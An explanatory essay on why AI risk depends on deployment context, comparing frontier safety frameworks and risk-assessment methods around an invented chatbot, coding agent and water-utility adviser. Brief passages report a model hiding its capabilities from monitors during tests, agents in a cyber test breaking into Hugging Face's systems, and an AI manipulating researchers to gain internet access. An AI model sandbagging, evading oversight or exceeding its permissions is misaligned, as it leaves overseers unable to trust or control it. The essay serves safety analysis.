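# How deployment context changes AI risk, and how safety triggers can take account of it

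## Why the same model can be safe in one place and dangerous in another

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks. In these, they name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to coach a novice through making a biological weapon, explain how they will test for them, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that has them. They test the model itself, but the same model can be harmless in one deployment and dangerous in another, because the harm it does also depends on who can use it, what it can do without human approval, and what happens when its output is wrong.

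### Models, systems and deployments

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer or a command. A system is the model plus the software around it, which may include standing instructions, input and output filters, and tools such as a web browser. A deployment is a system in use, with particular people and for a particular purpose. The deployment context is everything about that use outside the model.

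*AI Safety* (2026), a paper on building assurance into AI systems, separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight around it. The boundary between a model and its surroundings can shift, though, because a finished chatbot with all its filters can become one component of a hospital's records system. According to the paper, the larger system then needs its own assessment.

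Hazard and risk are different things, though people often use the words as synonyms. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, defines a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. Petrol on a garage floor is a hazard whether or not anyone strikes a match. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. By that definition, a system can contain a hazard and still be safe if its surroundings keep the risk low enough.

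### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

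An if-then commitment is the promise attached to a threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the danger next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment, which requires little of the sceptics beyond testing.

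Developers have found it hard to tell when a model has crossed a risk threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a revision of its policy and reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. OpenAI has since concluded that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework.

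In Karnofsky's example, the "then" half of the commitment restricts where and how people may use the model, but the "if" half depends only on the model itself. A trigger is any observable condition that obliges someone to act, so a change in use could be one too, but a commitment of this form doesn't include it. If a company moves a model from answering questions to running machinery, and the model's abilities stay the same, the commitment doesn't require anyone to reassess the model. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, do have thresholds that depend partly on use.

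### One model in three places

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. Three organisations use the same model with the same weights. Its developer offers it as (a) a consumer chatbot. A software company uses it as (b) a coding agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and lets it change the live systems that serve the company's customers. A water utility uses it as (c) a control-room adviser that reads sensor data and recommends pump settings and chlorine doses.

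| | (a) Consumer chatbot | (b) Coding agent | (c) Control-room adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Writes text to the user | Runs commands and changes live systems without approval of each step | Reads sensors and recommends; cannot change a setting |
| Reach | 20 million people a week | 40 engineers, and every customer of the live systems | 6 operators, and 300,000 people who drink the water |
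| Users | Anyone, including children and people in distress | Trained staff | Trained and vetted staff |
| What depends on the output | Whatever each user decides to do with it | The company's services and data | A town's drinking water |

Deployments of the same model can differ in permissions, reach, users, and what depends on the output. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a guide to preventing AI systems from escaping human control, holds that tightening a system's permissions reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm, other things being equal. It also says that no safeguard can justify some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting held for the US National Science Foundation, gives everyday examples of two of the other factors. A robot that spills water is a bigger problem in the home of a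 person who needs care than in a laboratory, and a fleet of cars that share the same bad decision-making does more damage than one bad driver.

Suppose the model misplaces a decimal point once in every 50,000 unit conversions. If each chatbot user asks for one conversion a week, that makes about 400 errors a week. Most of them spoil a recipe, but an occasional one may concern a child's dose of medicine. The coding agent does perhaps 1,000 conversions a week, so it makes the error only about once a year, but that error can set a memory limit at a tenth of what a service needs and take the service down before an engineer has looked. The control-room adviser does ten conversions a day, so it gives a wrong chlorine dose about once in fourteen years. That dose can harm people only if an operator accepts the figure, the dosing pump can deliver it, and the alarms sound too late, but it would then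 reach the whole town's drinking water.

The order reverses for a different hazard. Suppose the model can also explain how to make a poison. The chatbot serves 20 million strangers, and one of them may want to know. The water utility's six vetted operators very probably don't, so the utility can give this hazard little thought. How the three places rank from safe to dangerous therefore depends on the hazard. A threshold for help with weapons suits the chatbot well but has almost no bearing on what could go wrong in the control room.

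*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) adds another factor to these four, the readiness of the institution using the model. It compares a multinational that has its own lawyers and audits with a small recruitment platform that buys a hiring tool off the shelf. The European Union's AI Act puts both in the same risk class, although only the multinational is likely to notice when the tool starts treating applicants unfairly.

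### Safety as a property of whole systems

Engineers concluded that safety depends on context decades before anyone applied the idea to language models. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) traces this view to the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F missile entering service, four of the 71 had blown up in their silos during tests. One silo was lost even though its lift worked as designed. The designers had planned the lift's counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and nobody had considered that a crew would need to lower the fuelled missile when there was no war. These programmes led to a discipline called system safety, which studies how the parts of a system interact, including people and surroundings.

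*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) distinguishes reliability from safety. An engineer can work out a valve's reliability, the probability that it will keep meeting its specification, on a bench. But the book calls it meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without saying which plant it is in. Similarly, a gun is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but firing it in the mall is far more dangerous. Accidents can happen even when every part works. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, they produced a spurious signal, as engineers knew they would. The software took the signal to mean touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

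The closest precedent for a model that is safe in one place and dangerous in another is probably the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Leveson and Turner report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that an earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error that was implicated in two deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that block dangerous settings, which limited what the error could do. Leveson writes in *Safeware* that the manufacturer relied on the computer in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of those interlocks. Inspecting the faulty code alone would have revealed the same error in both machines, but not that it would kill people only in the Therac-25.

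### The argument that safety is not a model property

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) give the best-known version of this idea for AI. They object to the assumption, which they think is too common to be noticed, that a developer can make a model safe and then release it. Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email might remind somebody of a project deadline and ask them to open an attachment. Only the attachment is malicious, and the person who requests the email has no reason to show it to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails, including marketing emails.

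Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside it, which someone with bad intentions can withhold from the model. The model must then either refuse every request of that kind, most of them innocent, or answer them all. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times more than false ones, so a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading frame afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work equally well on emails written by people.

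They grant exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and text that a model has memorised from copyrighted works. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they expect it to hold less strongly for accidents, bias and several other failures. They think it makes sense to study the model where people rely too much on faulty legal or medical advice. They also do not call safety training useless.

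Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. It is more useful to ask how to tell which interventions belong at which level, and a correction in Narayanan and Kapoor's footnotes partly answers this. They had first listed intimate images made without consent among their exceptions, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. They accepted the point but added that a developer can reasonably refuse all intimate images, because refusing innocent requests for them matters much less than refusing innocent requests for emails. On this reasoning, developers can build a blanket refusal into the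 model when few legitimate users need a kind of output, but have to put the defence elsewhere when nearly everyone needs it.

Two of the essay's premises have weakened since 2024. The first is that a model sees one request at a time. Models now browse the web, run code and take long series of actions. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the whole scheme in its context, so training it to refuse is more useful than it was. This only partly solves the problem, because an attacker can still split the job among several accounts. The essay also played down the danger of biological weapons, arguing that the information is already online and the hard parts are in the laboratory. Anthropic has been unable to make a strong case that the risk is low, so that argument now looks weak.

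The claim that the risk of a deployment can't be judged from the model alone is well supported. Participants in the National Science Foundation's workshop agreed that safety depends on context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from work on safety assurance, saying that a change in the tools, the prompts or the way people work with a model can materially alter the risk. Yet audits that cover both AI systems and the organisations running them are still uncommon, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

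Deployment context affects how dangerous a model is, but the model itself is still worth measuring and changing. Abilities and error rates belong to a model in roughly the way that reliability belongs to a valve, and in both cases they can vary with conditions. Leveson concedes that heat or magnetic interference can affect a valve's reliability, and Karnofsky warns that a model which seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it once somebody prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply. Even training to refuse may not survive, since whoever holds the weights can undo it. That is a reason to keep some dangerous knowledge out of the training data, though doing so is far from a complete solution. *Position* (2026), a paper on controlling what models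 can do, sorts the available controls into those on training data, those on the weights and those on the running system, and argues for combining them because each fails in its own way when used alone.

In the invented example, the chatbot's developer has good reason to work on the model itself, because 20 million strangers can ask it about poisons. The software company would do better to start with the coding agent's permissions. The water utility can fit its dosing pump with a physical limit, which will hold regardless of what the adviser recommends or which model it uses.

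## Checking what capability thresholds cover and what they miss

By the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve AI developers have published safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, puts capability thresholds first among the things these frameworks have in common. The frameworks differ much more in how they handle deployment context, and the differences tend to be in the small print, such as a footnote that defines severe harm or an example in brackets. To audit a framework for context, it helps to pick one particular harm in one particular deployment and follow it through the text until it drops out. Six questions cover most of the places where that can happen:

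1. How bad must a harm be before the framework applies?
2. What makes a risk eligible for a threshold?
3. Does the threshold mention use, or only ability?
4. Under what conditions does the developer test the model?
5. Which changes after release oblige the developer to assess it again?
6. Do the safeguards depend on the deployment?

The misplaced decimal point from the invented example is a good test case because it leads to three quite different harms: a wrong dose of medicine for a child, a service outage and a wrong dose of chlorine.

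### OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI's ability to speed up AI research). Each area has a High threshold, at which OpenAI promises safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, at which it also promises them during development.

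A footnote defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The coding agent's outage doesn't meet this definition. The chlorine dose very probably doesn't either, since even two thousand grave injuries would mean one in every 150 people who drink the town's water. The chatbot's errors are harder to classify because they could add up to a lot of harm over the years, and it is unclear from the footnote whether injuries to separate users count together. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. But under this framework, that other work has no capability threshold and doesn't include the promise to hold a model back.

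OpenAI then tracks a capability if "the capability creates a risk" that meets five criteria. On a strict reading, the quoted words alone exclude all three harms, because a misplaced decimal point comes from a lapse in the model's ability and not from the ability itself. The five criteria then exclude more.

| Criterion | What it requires | Context-driven harm it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Accidents nobody has traced in advance, such as two protections failing together in one customer's plant |
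| Measurable | Tests of capability closely track the potential for the harm | Harm that grows with reliance or permissions while test scores stay the same |
| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in severe harm | Small harms to many people, or a disaster in a single town |
| Net new | The outcome was out of reach with older tools, such as those of 2021 | Familiar accidents, such as wrong doses and outages, that AI makes more common |
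| Instantaneous or irremediable | The severe harm comes at once, or no feasible remedy exists | Slow and correctable harm, such as operators losing the habit of checking figures |

The "measurable" criterion probably matters most for context. Suppose the water utility cuts its night shift from two operators to one. A wrong dose is now more likely to reach the town, but tests of the model would give the same results. "Net new" is less strict than it looks, because OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or for that cost. Cheap, automated mass fraud might qualify. The last criterion is a poor fit for harm that builds up slowly and then arrives all at once. When operators gradually stop checking the adviser's figures, the harm is at first slow and easy to correct, so it doesn't meet the criterion at the stage when somebody ought to act.

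The criteria are fairly reasonable, because nobody can check whether a developer has kept its promise if the threshold can't be measured. But they select for risks that a laboratory can test, so an auditor shouldn't treat the list of tracked risks as a list of every serious risk.

### Why persuasion lost its threshold

Version 1 of OpenAI's framework also covered persuasion. Its Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Version 2 leaves persuasion to other policies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely on its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release.

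OpenAI says it excluded persuasion risks because the framework concerns severe harm, as defined in the footnote, and these risks do not fit the criteria. The definition covers only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election may matter a great deal without causing any of these on the required scale.

OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing, since the danger in a persuasive message depends on who sends it, why, and to how many people. That is a good reason not to rely on a test of the model, but a weaker reason to give up the commitment, because OpenAI could have attached it to a different trigger, such as the discovery of a large influence campaign on its service. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion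 often calls for a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI.

### When a change in use reopens the assessment

OpenAI's framework applies again after any "significant change in the deployment conditions" of an existing model that makes the earlier report on its capabilities or its safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI gives three examples: allowing fine-tuning (letting customers train the model further), releasing the weights, and adding significant new features. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, decides ambiguous cases.

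The clause is narrower than it sounds, because the framework covers a new or updated deployment only if it has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. Suppose OpenAI had developed the model in the invented example. If it added a feature that let the coding agent change live systems, it might well have to reassess the model for weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, but not for the possibility of an outage. If the chatbot grew from 2 million users to 20 million, its features would stay the same. And if the water utility connected the adviser to its pumps, OpenAI might never find out.

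Deployment context matters much more once a model has crossed a capability threshold. When OpenAI chooses safeguards, its staff identify how the proposed deployment could lead to severe harm and estimate the residual risk. They may argue that only trustworthy people will have access, or that the model lacks the permissions to cause that harm. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend different deployment conditions.

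OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement depends partly on how a model is used. A model reaches it when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. A benchmark alone can't show whether a model has reached this threshold, because the impact also depends on how much work the researchers give the model.

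### The argument from full elicitation

A good argument for leaving context out of most thresholds rests on how developers test. Testers try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, it should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could. The aim is to approximate everything the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model.

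A test of this kind already assumes the worst context. Suppose that testers, using full elicitation, can get at least as much capability from the model as people can in any deployment. If that capability is still below the minimum a harm requires, the test rules out the harm in every deployment. For example, if a model with no refusals and the best tools can't walk a novice through making a weapon, it can't do so as a water utility's adviser either, so the utility's deployment doesn't need a separate assessment for that harm.

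OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows the method in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for the model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model meets this threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

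Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Since those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it built a series of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

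OpenAI points out that the benchmark results come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which is meant for defensive security work, not from the default version. The rating therefore reflects what the model can do with fewer restrictions on its cyber abilities than most customers have. When OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it gave the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model also refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high-risk, and OpenAI monitors all external use in which the model has tools. The safeguards triggered by the threshold therefore depended heavily on who the customers were, although the threshold itself did not refer to them.

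The argument mostly holds for misuse that takes rare skill, but it has gaps. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model. It also fits its testing to the access it expects to give, so a test of a hosted model may not cover the same model with published weights. The clause on deployment conditions is useful in that case. A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without being detected. A threshold for exceptional ability doesn't help with phishing, because phishing takes so little skill.

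The argument also covers only models below the threshold. A result of *C* < *T* clears every deployment at once, but a result above *T* doesn't identify which deployments are dangerous. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, so the useful question for its strongest models is already who gets which abilities and under what controls.

The argument fails for harm from error, reliance or scale, which needs no dangerous ability. The number of harmful mistakes depends roughly on how often people use the model, how often it is wrong, and how many of its mistakes nobody catches. If the chatbot's audience doubles to 40 million, its weekly conversion errors double from 400 to 800, even though the model and its test scores stay the same. A better model may make fewer errors, but its users may also check less of its work. Full elicitation can mislead because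 testers choose the settings that bring out the model's best performance, whereas the water utility needs to know how often the model fails in the utility's own settings.

OpenAI does test for some ordinary failures. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic workplace settings, and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. These results are useful evidence about context, but the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for either kind of failure, so a bad result would not by itself require OpenAI to delay a release under that framework.

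### The promised rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI has accepted that its framework should take more account of a model's surroundings. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No customer was involved. The framework calls for safeguards on a model rated High in cybersecurity before external deployment and before "large-scale internal deployment", but it isn't obvious that a test run counts as either. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

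OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company would change the framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, noted that most of the document dated to 2023. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines for training and said that a framework to codify them was in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. That is closer to a framework organised by context, but a version 3 does not seem to have appeared by early December. An auditor should still work from the April 2025 text and treat the later statements as additions to it.

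### Anthropic's threshold for reliance and access

Anthropic goes further in the "if" half of its commitments. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, lists four thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The threshold for misaligned AI systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings shows why the heading includes "usage". It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

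Heavy reliance and extensive access depend on the deployment, so a model with only moderate abilities could cross this threshold without further training if a company gave it more access or came to rely on it heavily. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside the major AI companies, where a model could interfere with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety. Later it might apply in governments. The measures Anthropic thinks the industry will need also concern context, and include dividing up access, reviewing code and restricting what AI systems do inside the company.

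The row still covers a narrow set of harms. The control-room adviser would not meet it, because a decimal error that affects one town's water supply is neither sabotage nor a global catastrophe. Anthropic's policy as a whole deals with the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It also gives no measure of heavy reliance, so an outsider would struggle to tell when a system had crossed the threshold.

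Anthropic's promise for this row is also fairly weak. It commits to describing its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk in its periodic risk reports. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, but it presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation but does not guarantee it.

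Events outside any test can also trigger the threshold in another row, on automated research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI progress ran at double the expected pace and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The policy also requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. If a large customer has an unusual use, that review may be more likely than any of the thresholds to catch a problem.

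### Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's other framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has two kinds of capability threshold, called Critical Capability Levels and Tracked Capability Levels. The second kind is new, and Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it only in certain areas. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still leaves much to the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

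Google has recently made the same division as OpenAI. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against these capability levels and covers trusted access and monitoring after launch in a separate chapter on safeguards.

The clauses closest to a general trigger for changes in use are in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI wrote it mainly to satisfy regulators, and it addresses California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the newer document sets a far lower threshold for harm. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A contaminated water supply could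 reach that threshold. The chatbot's scattered errors would not, however many there were, because each is a separate incident.

The document also brings persuasion back, as "harmful manipulation", because the regulators' categories include it. But OpenAI sets no capability levels for it, calls its approach exploratory, and says monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

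For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reason to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, has materially increased the risk. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. At the six-month check, OpenAI can therefore pass over a model whose capabilities are unchanged, even if its use has changed a great deal. The commitment to update a report when a model's use increases the risk should still cover such a case, but only if somebody notices it between checks.

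### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI compared twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion, giving less credit for vague language such as "may consider" than for a firm promise. Two researchers split the first scoring, and two more checked it.

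| | Overall | Identifying risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 54% |

The deployment criteria come under risk treatment. They cover safeguards on a released model, including filters and usage monitoring, and whether the developer keeps checking that those safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues recognise that a developer may need new safeguards when outside threats change, even if the model's abilities stay the same. But they define deployment measures as protections against misuse, so a developer could presumably do well on those measures without saying what happens when a customer relies on a wrong answer.

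The scores for identifying risks are more relevant to deployment context. None of the twelve developers scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed, and most scored zero. This matters because a harm from an unusual deployment is quite likely to be one that nobody listed. Most developers also fail to explain why they left particular risks out. OpenAI and Meta get credit for publishing criteria, though the researchers add that neither explains why the excluded categories don't meet them. Google DeepMind was the only developer to cover all four areas the study suggests, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped.

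The scores measure what a company has written down, and its practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, and SaferAI had helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, so it does not count the current threshold on reliance and access.

These frameworks take some account of deployment context. OpenAI considers it when choosing safeguards, and Anthropic has written it into a threshold. For catastrophic misuse, leaving context out of the threshold is defensible as long as the model stays below that threshold. But the frameworks effectively ignore context for harm from error, reliance or scale that falls short of catastrophe. If the water utility let the adviser control its dosing pump, the change would cross no capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness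 Framework and no threshold of either kind in Anthropic's policy, and neither document would require the utility to tell the developer.

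## Describing a deployment and estimating its risk

No framework obliges the water utility to reassess its adviser, so unless its supplier or regulator asks for a reassessment, the utility has to start one itself. The reassessment has five steps, in this order: define the boundary of the system, write a deployment profile, trace how harm could occur, estimate how much harm to expect, and test the system in the conditions in which people will use it. An estimate made before tracing the routes to harm will cover only the failures that came to mind first.

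Older safety-critical industries start in much the same way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that safety management always begins by scoping the system and its context. They say much recent work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) for advanced AI relies too heavily on tests of the finished system not finding problems.

### Drawing the boundary

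The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers can at least partly control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. For the water utility, the system includes the adviser and its instructions, the sensors, the operators and their shift pattern, the dosing pump and the alarms. The weather, the river and the training of the model are outside it, although the utility may be able to decide when to accept a model update.

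In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automated insulin system and tools that turn text into images. They drew boundaries around the processes of building and using each system, rather than around the model alone, because developers said they had little control over what a model learns. General-purpose tools needed narrow boundaries. "Use of the demo" was too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, whereas making and publishing one storyboard involves prompts, filters and a decision to publish, all of which somebody controls. By the same reasoning, the consumer chatbot needs several assessments, one of which might cover adults asking about their symptoms.

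### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

What a model can do in one setting is often much less than what it could do in another. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, explain the difference through affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has around it. An internet connection is an affordance. The term is broader than permissions, because it also covers how many people the system interacts with. They distinguish three sets of capabilities:

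- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to hold a conversation.
- Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web can't do so without a connection.
- Reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it can obtain for itself. In their example, a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find an online calculator.

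The contextual set is a subset of the reachable set, which is a subset of the absolute set. New affordances enlarge the contextual and reachable sets but don't change the absolute set.

The control-room adviser probably has the absolute capability to write commands for a dosing pump, since the same model works elsewhere as a coding agent. Dosing isn't among its contextual capabilities, because it has no connection to the pump. Whether dosing is reachable depends on details that nobody may have checked, such as whether operators paste the adviser's text straight into the pump's console. Capabilities can also become reachable through people. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable system with only a terminal might manipulate researchers into giving it internet access, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises planning for this kind of manipulation whenever someone grants an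 affordance.

Full elicitation is meant to measure absolute capabilities, and a list of permissions describes contextual ones. Reachable capabilities are easy to miss because neither covers them.

Standing instructions and databases are a special case because Sharkey and colleagues treat them as parts of the system that change its absolute capabilities. A model that can't hack may gain some ability to do so if its instructions include the manual for a hacking tool. An assessor therefore needs to know what the system reads as well as what it can act on.

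### The deployment profile

The deployment profile records all this in one place. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the control-room adviser.

| Field | What to record | Control-room adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended uses, and uses ruled out | Recommends pump settings and chlorine doses; not for use during a contamination alert |
| Model and system | Version, instructions, databases and filters, and who can change each | Supplier's model; instructions and plant manuals from the utility |
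| Permissions | Tools, data and actions, and which actions need approval | Reads sensors; cannot change a setting |
| Reachable affordances | What the system could obtain through people or connected machines | Operators can paste its text into the pump console |
| Users | Training, motives and vulnerability | 6 trained and vetted operators |
| Reach | People, organisations and interactions | 200 recommendations a day; 300,000 people drink the water |
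| What depends on the output | What happens if it is wrong, late or missing | The chlorine dose; operators can still calculate it by hand |
| Oversight | Who checks the output, what they see and how long they have | One operator approves each dose, usually within two minutes |
| Limits and recovery | What caps the harm or reverses it | Chlorine alarm; no physical limit on the pump yet; nobody can recall water that people have drunk |
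| Institution | Who owns the risk, and with what skills | Operations manager; no AI specialist on the staff |
| Assumptions | Facts which, if they changed, would make the profile wrong | Two operators on every shift; notice before each model update |

People are most likely to leave the last row blank, but it is probably the most useful later. If the utility has written down that it assumes two operators on every shift, whoever cuts the night shift to one operator may notice that the assessment no longer holds.

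### Tracing how harm could occur

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways a system could cause harm, including when every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws a diagram showing who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Third, the analyst looks for circumstances in which each control action, meaning each command or instruction in the diagram, would be unsafe. Fourth, the analyst works out why those unsafe actions might happen.

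The circumstances matter because hardly any command is always unsafe; engineers would have left such a command out. An aircraft's automatic brakes are meant to engage on landing, but braking during take-off could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. According to the handbook, a control action can be unsafe in only four ways. For the utility, one hazard is that water leaves the works with too much or too little chlorine, and the relevant control action is "set the chlorine dose".

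| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The operator leaves the dose alone after heavy rain has washed bacteria into the river |
| Somebody takes it | The operator sets ten times the right dose during normal running |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator raises the dose an hour after the dirty water has gone through |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The operator keeps an emergency dose running after the river has cleared |

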